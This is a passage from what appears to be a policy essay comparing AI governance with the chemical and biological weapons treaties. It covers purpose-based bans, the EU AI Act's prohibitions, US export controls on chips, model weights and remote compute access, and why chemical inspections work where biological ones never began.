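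In the last case, a company plans a training run of 10^27 FLOP and declares no product. Research is a peaceful activity, and the company can truthfully say it hopes for a better general assistant. It cannot describe the type of model precisely, because developers learn some of what a large model can do only after training it. The clause therefore permits the run. The wording of the BWC would help a little, since the company would have to justify the run instead of denying a bad motive, but "a better general assistant" would justify a run of almost any size.

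Intent is also the wrong test if the worry is a very capable system escaping its operators' control, because hardly any developer intends that. Drafters could presume a forbidden intent, as a draft treaty on superintelligence does, but then the developer's actual purpose would matter much less.

### Where scale is evidence and where it is not

The test of type used for chemicals has fairly good counterparts in AI. Inspectors could examine a model's training data, the scoring that guides its training, and the tools connected to the finished model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives the example of Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset created to train a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A port authority might need software that recognises ships, but it has no reason to pick out their missile components.

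The number of chips can be evidence of undeclared work when the declared job is narrow. Suppose a ministry rents chips to summarise field reports with a model of 100 billion weights. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so a page of 700 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^14. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second could in theory process nearly 250,000 pages a day. Even if real systems are ten times slower, 20,000 chips could summarise about 500 million pages a day. No ministry receives that many field reports, so an inspector could reasonably conclude that most of the chips were doing something else.

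No such calculation is possible for general models. More computation tends to make a general model better at many tasks at once, so its developer always has a peaceful reason to want more. There is also no stockpile to measure, because one file of weights, unlike a supply of gas, can be used in any number of attacks without running out.

A useful weapon may need little computation, so a small amount does not show that a model is harmless either. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. The specimen clause permits ordinary military models of this kind.

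### The objection that nobody could verify the ban

The main argument against purpose-based AI bans rests on three premises.

Inspectors can see chips, data and code, but not what a government means to do with them. Gupta and Reddie accept that intent is difficult to prove, and add that it is an insufficient basis for prevention. Their definition of AI weaponisation therefore covers both intentional harmful use and any system with the immediate capability to cause harm, whatever its developer intended. This avoids the need to prove intent but makes the definition much wider. It includes creating "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could cover an army's logistics model. That breadth may be acceptable for guiding export controls and disclosure rules, as Gupta and Reddie intend, but it would be excessive in a ban.

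Research on verification mostly studies things that are easier to measure than purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate computing hardware, confirm that known hardware is not carrying out a large training run, and check that model evaluations are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on identifying which models, data and code a developer used. It separates this from the question of whether the technical rules that inspectors can check would achieve what governments want.

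The next premise is that permitted and prohibited work use the same objects. This is largely true of chips and general models, which Hickey argues can make civilian and military intentions harder to tell apart, but less true of specialised data, scoring and tools. Chemistry has the same overlap. The experts of 1922 thought gases could not be restricted because industry used them too, and negotiators turned to banning purposes because they could not ban chlorine. This history contradicts an article from the Hoover Institution that treats the overlap as a difference between AI and chemistry because chemical agents "could be clearly identified and banned".

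The last premise, that no quantity is excessive for a general model, is the strongest of the three because AI does differ from chemistry in this respect. A country needs almost no nerve agent for legitimate purposes, but its legitimate demand for general AI has no obvious limit.

Critics conclude from these premises that nobody can verify compliance. They are probably right about general models if verification means that foreign inspectors establish a purpose from what they find in a data centre. But a ban can also work in other ways.

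### Using the criterion without inspecting purposes

The criterion can decide what is legal while inspectors check something else, as happens under the CWC. The ban covers every toxic chemical, but in 2000 Perry Robinson counted 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals on the lists that guide declarations and routine inspections. Daniel Feakes, a researcher who had worked at the OPCW, explains in UNIDIR's *The CWC Review Conference* (2002) that the organisation's staff monitor only a small fraction of members' obligations. National authorities are responsible for the rest, and intelligence agencies do much of the monitoring. An AI treaty could likewise ban certain purposes and have inspectors count chips and estimate FLOP.

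*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, claiming that the chemical model works even where harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use. The evidence for this is weaker. By the end of 2001, only 111 of the CWC's 145 members had given the OPCW information about their national authorities, and many had passed no law to implement the treaty. Some members also tried to limit the treaty to listed chemicals, which would have removed most of the criterion's effect.

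A national authority is also unlikely to stop its own government from cheating. The BWC had the criterion but no inspectors, and by the mid-1980s, according to Perry Robinson, persuasive evidence was accumulating that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. The criterion made the Soviet programme illegal, which gave other governments grounds to protest, but did not stop it.

The criterion is more useful against private offenders. The CWC obliges its members to apply the ban to people on their territory, and Feakes points out that terrorists will not confine themselves to listed chemicals. Criminal courts routinely decide questions of intent, using search warrants and sworn testimony.

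The breadth of the criterion can cause trouble in court. American prosecutors used the law that implements the CWC to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on a romantic rival's car door, letterbox and doorknob. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Bond's purpose was not peaceful, but in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover such a local crime. A broadly worded AI clause could lead prosecutors to bring equally minor cases.

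The criterion also helps investigators assign responsibility after an attack. Since 2018 the OPCW has had a team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and Walker notes that it has reported clearly on the Syrian government's guilt. Some of those attacks used chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules. The purpose is clear when a helicopter drops a cylinder of chlorine on a town, but by the time investigators assign responsibility, people have already died.

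Documents and witnesses can sometimes show a project's purpose earlier. AI projects leave detailed records, including datasets, test results, messages between engineers and the code that scores a model's answers. The reversed scoring in the toxicity model comes close to a written statement of what its operators wanted. Engineers can also testify or defect. Such evidence is most useful to a court that can seize computers. It is much less useful to foreign inspectors, because a government running a secret project can classify or falsify its records.

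### Objective and effect in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI practices, and lawmakers amended the article in 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the revised text, which combines several ways of separating prohibited practices from permitted ones.

The first two bans cover manipulative systems and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both apply when a system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator that can show this effect therefore doesn't have to prove intent. Other bans depend on purpose. For example, employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

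The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places resembles the CWC's list of permitted purposes. Police may use the technology only for certain objectives, such as finding an abducted person or preventing an imminent threat to life, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Rival states would find it hard to arrange this kind of outside, case-by-case review of purposes under a treaty.

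The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Regulators can read these easily, but a dishonest provider can leave the forbidden purpose out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deals with this weakness in two new bans, one on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary from July.

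Under the new bans, a provider breaks the law by marketing a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the law by marketing a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. For users, only purpose counts, so someone who generates a forbidden image by accident does not break this rule, nor does someone who uses a badly protected system for lawful work.

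This division would improve the specimen clause, because regulators can make repeated requests to test whether an outcome is reproducible, and can compare the safeguards with the best in use elsewhere. The provider of a coding model would be liable if ordinary customers could reliably use it to disable a water system and the provider had not taken adequate precautions. Prosecutors would have to prove a forbidden purpose only in cases against customers.

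Openly released models make the division harder to apply. In April 2026, while lawmakers were still debating the wording, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse their systems, especially in open-source AI. The final text partly meets this concern by requiring only reasonable safeguards and taking the method of release into account. But users who fine-tune an open model may remove its safeguards. If regulators regard such fine-tuning as a significant technical modification, providers of open models will have much less to fear from the rule.

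A treaty would also have to apply earlier than Article 5 does. The Act exempts exclusively military systems, and it also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Regulators can examine the effects of a finished product, but the company with the 10^27 FLOP run does not have one yet.

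## Control lists for chips, models and weights

Textile mills use thiodiglycol for dyeing, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas. A government can put the chemical on a published control list with a quantity, and anyone who makes or ships more than that has to report it or get a licence. Officials judge the chemical's purpose once, when they decide whether it belongs on the list, so a customs officer can apply the list without having to judge each buyer's intentions.

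The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American controls on AI chips and justifies them by how the chips might be used. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) mentions weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. But whether the controls cover a particular chip depends mostly on a numerical calculation.

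### Three schedules of chemicals

The CWC's lists are called schedules. In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter on trade, OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar compare the schedules by risk and civilian use.

| Schedule | Risk to the treaty's aims | Permitted use | Examples | Transfer to countries outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Little or none | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Forbidden |
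| 2 | Significant | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol; DMMP, a flame retardant | Forbidden since 2000 |
| 3 | Some | Possibly in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, for plastics; triethanolamine, for cosmetics and cement | Allowed with a certificate of end use |

NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* gives Indian industry a reprint of the Schedule 1 criteria, which include a history as a weapon, a structure close to that of a listed chemical, and a role in the last step of making a listed chemical. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to one another, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Both sides must notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer, the recipient may not pass the chemical on, and a country's total may not exceed one tonne.

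Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a buyer in a country outside the treaty must certify what a Schedule 3 chemical is for, who will use it and where those users are. Schedule 3 covers the chemicals with the most civilian trade, so a ban on transfers would do the most economic damage there. AI chips would belong in this kind of category, because ordinary companies buy them in huge numbers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban also covers chemicals that are not on its schedules, as the Novichok case showed, so the negotiators could leave chlorine off. Chlorine seems to qualify for Schedule 3, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in bulk. The negotiators presumably left it off because so many waterworks and factories would have had to report it. An AI treaty could likewise leave ordinary computers off its list and still prohibit some uses of them.

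### A number for every chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, reaches about 495 MacTOPS on 16-bit numbers, which gives a rating of 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the rating stays the same. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower the rating by quoting the speed for a different bit length.

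Anyone with a chip's specifications can do this calculation, so designers can use it to keep a chip under the limit. The first American rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a TPP of about 4,990 and connections of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP but connections of 400 gigabytes per second.

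A year later BIS dropped the test of connection speed and added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370, only 15 per cent of the H100's, but faster memory. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, when a finished model answers users, because the chip has to fetch the weights repeatedly. The limit had reflected a chip's value for training fairly well but its value for inference poorly. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 as well.

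Officials can also use the same kind of measurement to relax a control. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and introduced case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to certify that the chips perform below set limits and that American customers will not have to wait longer for theirs. The condition about waiting times protects American buyers but gives officials no information about how the chips will be used in China.

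### Speed limits for computers in the 1990s

The United States had already tried to control computer exports by speed. From 1996 it sorted countries into groups and measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For a group that included China, Russia and India, exporters needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian. Between those two figures, officials and exporters still had to establish which kind of buyer it was.

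Ordinary computers soon reached the limits. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its Power Mac G4 desktop and boasted that the government classed it as a weapon. The US government raised the limits repeatedly, to 190,000 MTOPS by January 2002, 95 times the military limit of 1996. Buyers could also get the performance of a large computer by linking many small ones, each below the limit. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a different formula.

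Despite this history, a rule that delays a rival's access to fast computers by three years may be worth having. But officials had to raise the limit because the computers it covered had become consumer goods, and leaving it unchanged would have severely restricted ordinary trade. Chips that train AI models are still expensive and come from few suppliers, so officials have more time before they must raise the limits on them, though probably not decades.

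### Weights above 10^26 FLOP

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the list from chips to models through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), gives the threshold as more than 10^26 training operations. The 20,000 chips that trained a model in a week in the data centre described earlier would have needed nearly five months to perform that many operations.

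The rule never had any practical effect. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, it took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove the entry for weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nobody can therefore say from experience whether the control would have worked, but some of its problems are clear from its design.

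Nobody can tell from a file of weights how much computation went into training the model, although a laboratory can measure the speed of a chip. The model in that data centre, trained on 8 trillion tokens, stayed far below the limit. Training it on 170 trillion tokens would have taken just over 10^26 FLOP, and the file would have been the same size. An official could test how well each model performs, but would need the developer's records or evidence from the data centre to establish how many FLOP its training took. Lists of chemicals differ in this respect, because chemists can identify sarin without knowing who made it.

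The rule also left out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. This made sense, since a licence cannot protect what is already public. But the rule would have covered fewer closed models each time somebody released a better open model, whether or not that model was dangerous.

### Whether the government can license weights at all

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one in the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Naming a model makes clear which item the rule covers, but it doesn't help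 a company tell which of its customers are foreign.

The directive also raised the question of whether using a model counts as an export. Users received answers over the internet but had no access to the weights, which stayed on servers. BIS had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. If use alone counts as an export, a French student in Boston may receive one by asking a chatbot for help with an essay.

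Requiring a licence to publish weights also raises a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment sharply limits the American government's power to require a licence for speech. The closest precedent is a case about encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged the rule that required a licence to export such software in the 1990s, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, the government loosened its rules, and no final ruling followed.

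Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because programmers write code partly for one another to read, and nobody can learn what a developer meant by reading 100 billion numbers. A court might see the weights file as a machine. But researchers publish weights so that others can examine and build on their work, which is a major purpose of scientific publication.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. These would make the system more likely to survive a lawsuit. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film. A treaty would not avoid the First Amendment problem, because American courts do not let treaties override the Constitution.

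Even a lawful licensing requirement has to apply before publication because, as Khawam notes, developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An American rule also cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its own weights. Khawam thinks that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, since a developer needs thousands of them to train a large model and a user needs at least a few to run it.

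### From items to customers

Chip controls have their own loophole, because BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers. Commerce reportedly paused its inquiry and stalled for months before blacklisting the company on 23 November 2026.

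A few days before that, BIS had changed the rule. According to its press release (BIS, 2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is an end-use control. This is a licence requirement that depends on who will use an item or for what. Suppliers need a licence if they know that listed chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China.

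"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. On the H100's rating, 757 chips stay below the limit and 758 exceed it. TMTPost's *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*, a Chinese trade-press analysis, likewise puts the limit at about 750 chips and notes that leading models often need tens of thousands. Training for longer can make up for some of the difference. A company with sole use of 757 chips as fast as those in the earlier example could train the same model in about six months instead of a week.

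BIS seems to have learned from the computer limits of the 1990s. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the chips in data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator gains little by splitting a cluster among several buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. For example, an operator that bought chips to serve Thai banks must get a licence before providing the same machines to a Chinese company in amounts above the limit. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

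Other parts of the rule are closer to an ordinary list, but they list countries. Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

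The technical list still determines which chips count and supplies the unit for measuring them. The rule now also uses the customer's nationality as a rough substitute for purpose. If a Shanghai pharmaceutical firm rents 1,000 H100s to look for a cancer drug, its supplier has to apply for a licence. A weapons maker in a country outside the embargoed group can rent the same machines without triggering this part of the rule. That may be reasonable for a government trying to slow down one rival, but it could hardly work in a treaty that the rival is supposed to sign.

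### Checking the recommender exemption

The rule again depends on purpose when it exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which posts a social network puts at the top. BIS justifies the exemption by saying that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". TMTPost reads the exemption as covering computing power used only for recommendations in shopping and social media, and excluding the training and running of generative AI.

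The data centre operator is the most likely to check what a customer is using its machines for. It can start with the customer's contract and then look at the machines' workload. A traditional recommender system spends much of its time looking up entries in enormous tables of users and products. It has to answer within a fraction of a second, and its workload rises in the evening, when people shop. A training run has no such peaks. If a customer claims to run a shop but its machines show no daily pattern, the operator has good reason to ask questions.

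Newer recommenders are harder to recognise. In 2024 researchers at Meta described one with 1.5 trillion parameters that treats a person's clicks and purchases as a sequence, much as a language model treats words, and training it involves the same dense arithmetic. A shopping assistant that chats with shoppers and then suggests shoes is both a recommender and generative AI. To classify it, the operator might have to read the customer's code, and few companies will hand over code that their sales depend on.

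A customer could also run a real recommender during the day and train something else on the same chips at night. To catch this, the operator would have to monitor the work continuously, which TMTPost expects to add to the cost of renting computing power. The operator also earns its money from the customer it is supposed to monitor. A managed service would be easier to check. The operator would install approved recommender software and the customer would supply only data, but large technology companies may refuse to work that way.

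A company that moves its recommender to exempt chips in Malaysia can then train a language model on the chips at home that it used for the recommender. Everything the company tells the Malaysian operator would be true, and no inspection of the overseas data centre can solve this problem.

The reasoning behind the exemption is also questionable. BIS's own list of dangers includes "weaponized disinformation", and a social network's recommender considerably affects how far disinformation spreads. BIS was presumably more worried about language models helping weapons designers and hackers. Still, the example shows that exempting an apparently harmless use can quickly lead back to an argument about harm.

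Another part of the rule suggests a way to handle such doubts. Chip factories cannot always tell what a customer's design will do, so BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless the evidence shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Officials could treat computing power similarly and require a licence unless the customer proves that the work is on a recommender system. Officials would then not have to prove a violation, but somebody would still have to judge the customer's proof.

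### Clear rules that go out of date

Control lists are attractive because they let people know in advance whether they are breaking the rules. An exporter can multiply three numbers to decide whether to apply for a licence, and a prosecutor can show a jury the same calculation. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a company's plans or a ministry's secrets.

Lists make disputes more manageable, though they do not end them. CWC members often disagree about how much of a listed chemical has crossed a border. Rautenbach and Kumar attribute this to causes such as mixtures, shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, and clerks who confuse units of weight. Members did not agree on a common meaning of "import" for these declarations until 2008. The work is tedious, but officials can resolve these disagreements by comparing paperwork, which they cannot do when the dispute is about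 what a government intends.

A clear rule achieves little without enforcement. Rhodium Group estimates that firm enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with ending licences for Nvidia's H200 in China, would raise the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times China's total to 12 times. This projection covers several policies, so it does not isolate the effect of the list, but it does suggest that the leaks are large compared with what the existing controls achieve.

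The strongest argument against lists is that the technology changes faster than they do. An export agency can revise its rules quickly, as BIS did several times with its chip rules between 2022 and 2026. Changing a treaty's list requires the consent of its members. The CWC took effect in 1997, and its members first changed the schedules in 2019. They acted faster once they had a reason, adding the Novichok agents about twenty months after the attack in England.

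The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models roughly every eight months. At that rate, if a treaty's members took twenty months to agree on a new threshold, the computing power needed would fall by more than 80 per cent in the meantime. A developer could then match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model with less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

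This problem affects chips less than weights. A better algorithm lets a developer do more with 757 chips, but it doesn't make the chips harder to count, and officials can lower the threshold. Weights have no fixed feature to measure in this way, and people can copy them in minutes. Inspectors could therefore use a list of chips to decide where to look, as they use the schedules for chemicals, provided the treaty also let someone revise the thresholds without reopening the whole agreement.

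## Whether AI resembles chemistry or biology

Nearly nine in ten of the industrial sites open to OPCW inspectors are covered because they make organic chemicals in bulk, on equipment that could also make a weapon, even though those chemicals are not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Biology has similar dual-use equipment, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which is 22 years older, has never given inspectors the right to enter a laboratory. Modeling an AI treaty on either field requires knowing why only the chemical treaty has inspections, and which of the reasons also apply to AI.

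### An ordinary year of chemical inspections

Companies report their listed chemicals to their government every year, and the government passes the figures to the OPCW. About 350 organisations in Britain supply this data, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

The OPCW then chooses sites to visit. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention receives at least 24 hours' notice for a Schedule 1 site, 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for any other site. The inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and check that nobody there is making a Schedule 1 chemical. The American Chemical Society calls these routine visits cooperative events.

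At the end of 2024 the OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 sites open to inspection in 80 countries. It inspected 200 during the year.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

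Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six of these inspections. None of the inspections ended in a formal finding of uncertainty, but 11 left issues that needed further attention, and inspectors asked for fuller declarations after 108. The trade figures are worse, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals large enough to declare. Still, the system operates among rival countries. China, which has the largest chemical industry, received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

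A factory operator who expects a routine visit every 30 years, probably without sampling, might risk cheating. The negotiators meant challenge inspections to address that. Any member can demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The host cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. Routine visits were meant to deter cheating at declared plants and challenge inspections to deter it at hidden ones.

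Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can still protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation, and it has to give access only to establish facts about that violation. In this arrangement, called managed access, the host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to listed chemicals and their breakdown products. These precautions are tolerable in a chemical plant because inspectors can still detect sarin with a swab when a control panel is covered, but in a data centre the evidence would be on the computers that the host had logged off.

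No country had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, when the OPCW wrote a background paper for a UN conference. For years, the United States accused Iran of violating the treaty but did not request an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources, may face a retaliatory request, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The OPCW has instead dealt with shortfalls through measures such as informal clarification and technical assistance (UNIDIR, 2023). These measures work better with careless governments than with dishonest ones.

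Syria's government was dishonest about its chemical weapons. After it joined the treaty in 2013, the OPCW oversaw the destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Over the next decade, Syria amended its declaration 20 times in response to questions from OPCW experts, adding a production plant, four research sites and six chemical agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues they had raised were still open. The government fell that December. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that a team sent in May 2026 found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. Inspectors had known for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they found these weapons only after the government fell.

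### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The BWC's drafters left out inspections, partly because the United States and Britain doubted that anyone could verify such a ban. After the Cold War, governments tried again, and in 1992 and 1993 their experts examined 21 possible measures. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a text of about 200 pages that provided for declarations of sites such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories, short visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations.

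On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the text. He said it "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In December the Americans proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up without agreement.

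Part of the objection to inspections came from biology. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and the world's declared stocks came to 72,304 tonnes, but a biological programme can keep just a vial and grow more when needed. A bacterium that divides every half hour has 2^40, or about a trillion, descendants after 20 hours if its food lasts. A government could therefore destroy its stock before an inspection and grow a new one afterwards, so inspectors who found nothing would have learned little.

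The plants are also small, and lawful operators sterilise their fermenters between batches anyway. The United States alone had thousands of sites with suitable equipment, and the protocol would have covered only a fraction of them.

Drug companies worried about their trade secrets. Their most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, and a swab taken to look for weapons could also carry that strain to a competitor. American chemical manufacturers had supported the CWC and helped to design its inspections, but American drug companies opposed routine visits. Biodefence laboratories raised a similar problem for governments, because their records show which agents a country cannot vaccinate against or detect.

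The European Union and other supporters thought the protocol worthwhile even if it could not prove compliance, because it would make cheating riskier and more expensive. The chemical record partly supports them, since a visit every 30 years does not prove compliance either. The United States replied that weak inspections create false confidence. Another obstacle was that Iran, China and several others wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments refused to do. Biology explains why the protocol's inspections would have been weak, but only partly explains why the negotiations failed.

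BWC members still exchange information about laboratories and outbreaks every year, but nobody inspects what they submit. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that stronger rules are unlikely soon. They want declarations, visits and inspections like those of the CWC when an opportunity comes.

### Seven features

Vaynman and Volpe distinguished the two fields by how widely armies and economies use them, but an inspector would notice more specific differences. AI has two columns in the table below because chips differ in nearly every row from the files and ideas used with them. The entries are rough, especially those for conversion time.

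| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI chips | AI weights and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity that matters | Tonnes for an army | Kilograms, which can regrow from a vial | Thousands to train a large model, a few to run one | One copy |
| Ease of copying | Every tonne needs more precursors | Living agents reproduce | Very hard | Minutes for a file; ideas travel with people |
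| Visible plant | Factories, though many look ordinary | Small and easy to mistake for a brewery | Large buildings with heavy power and cooling | None |
| Supply bottlenecks | Some precursors | Few, since many agents occur in nature | Strong, with one maker of the most advanced printing machines | None after publication |
| Time to convert from civilian use | Often weeks or longer | Often days | None, because the next job can be different | Sometimes hours of fine-tuning |
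| Dependence on tacit skill | High, but falling | High, especially in turning an agent into a weapon | High for making chips and running big clusters | Low for using a model, high for inventing a better one |
| Trace after clean-up | Breakdown products can last for years | Ambiguous, since many agents have natural or medical sources | Chips remain, but operators can erase logs | Little on a wiped drive |

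Tacit skill means what people learn by practice and find hard to write down.

The last row helps chemical inspectors most. In November 2018, samples from Barzah, a Syrian research centre, contained a Schedule 2 chemical from a family that includes breakdown products of nerve agents. Six years later, the OPCW was still asking Syria to explain it.

An inspection delay that chemical residues survive would give an operator time to remove data. The verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host of a challenge inspection wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before admitting them to the site. Inspectors can watch the gates in the meantime, which may stop a lorry full of shells from leaving. But an operator with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send a 200-gigabyte file of model weights abroad in less than three minutes and then erase the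 original.

### Counting chips as if they were chemicals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, modelled partly on the CWC, proposes eleven mechanisms, including a global register of computing equipment, records of who has held each chip since it left the factory, identity checks on buyers, and production quotas. Chemical authorities track precursors through the economy in much the same way. Ansari (2026) explains the reasoning behind such proposals in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large-scale computing uses enough power for outsiders to detect it, sellers can withhold the chips, and computation can be measured in FLOP. Data, algorithms and trained models do not have all three of these properties.

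An inspector could borrow the chemist's method of comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it. The 20,000 chips in the data centre described at the beginning can perform 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a week. If the operator declared jobs that add up to 4 × 10^24, the missing 8 × 10^23 would be enough to train a model with 40 billion weights on more than 3 trillion tokens. But chips often wait for data or for one another, and they sometimes fail. If they ran one sixth slower than the inspector assumed, nothing would be missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists among its open research questions the problem of estimating how efficiently a given job can use a cluster.

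Other tools are at a similar stage. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Secure counters inside the chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in the few firms that could install them. For now, the rules on computing power that Ansari reviewed in the European Union, the United States and Britain depend on figures that developers report themselves. AI governance is closer to the biological treaty than to the chemical one because it has a few declarations and no inspectors to check them.

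The comparison with chemistry has a more lasting weakness. Chips are equipment, so they correspond to a chemical plant's vats and pipes, not to its products. Finding sarin at a plant is strong evidence of prohibited work because sarin has almost no civilian use, but no chip is incriminating in this way.

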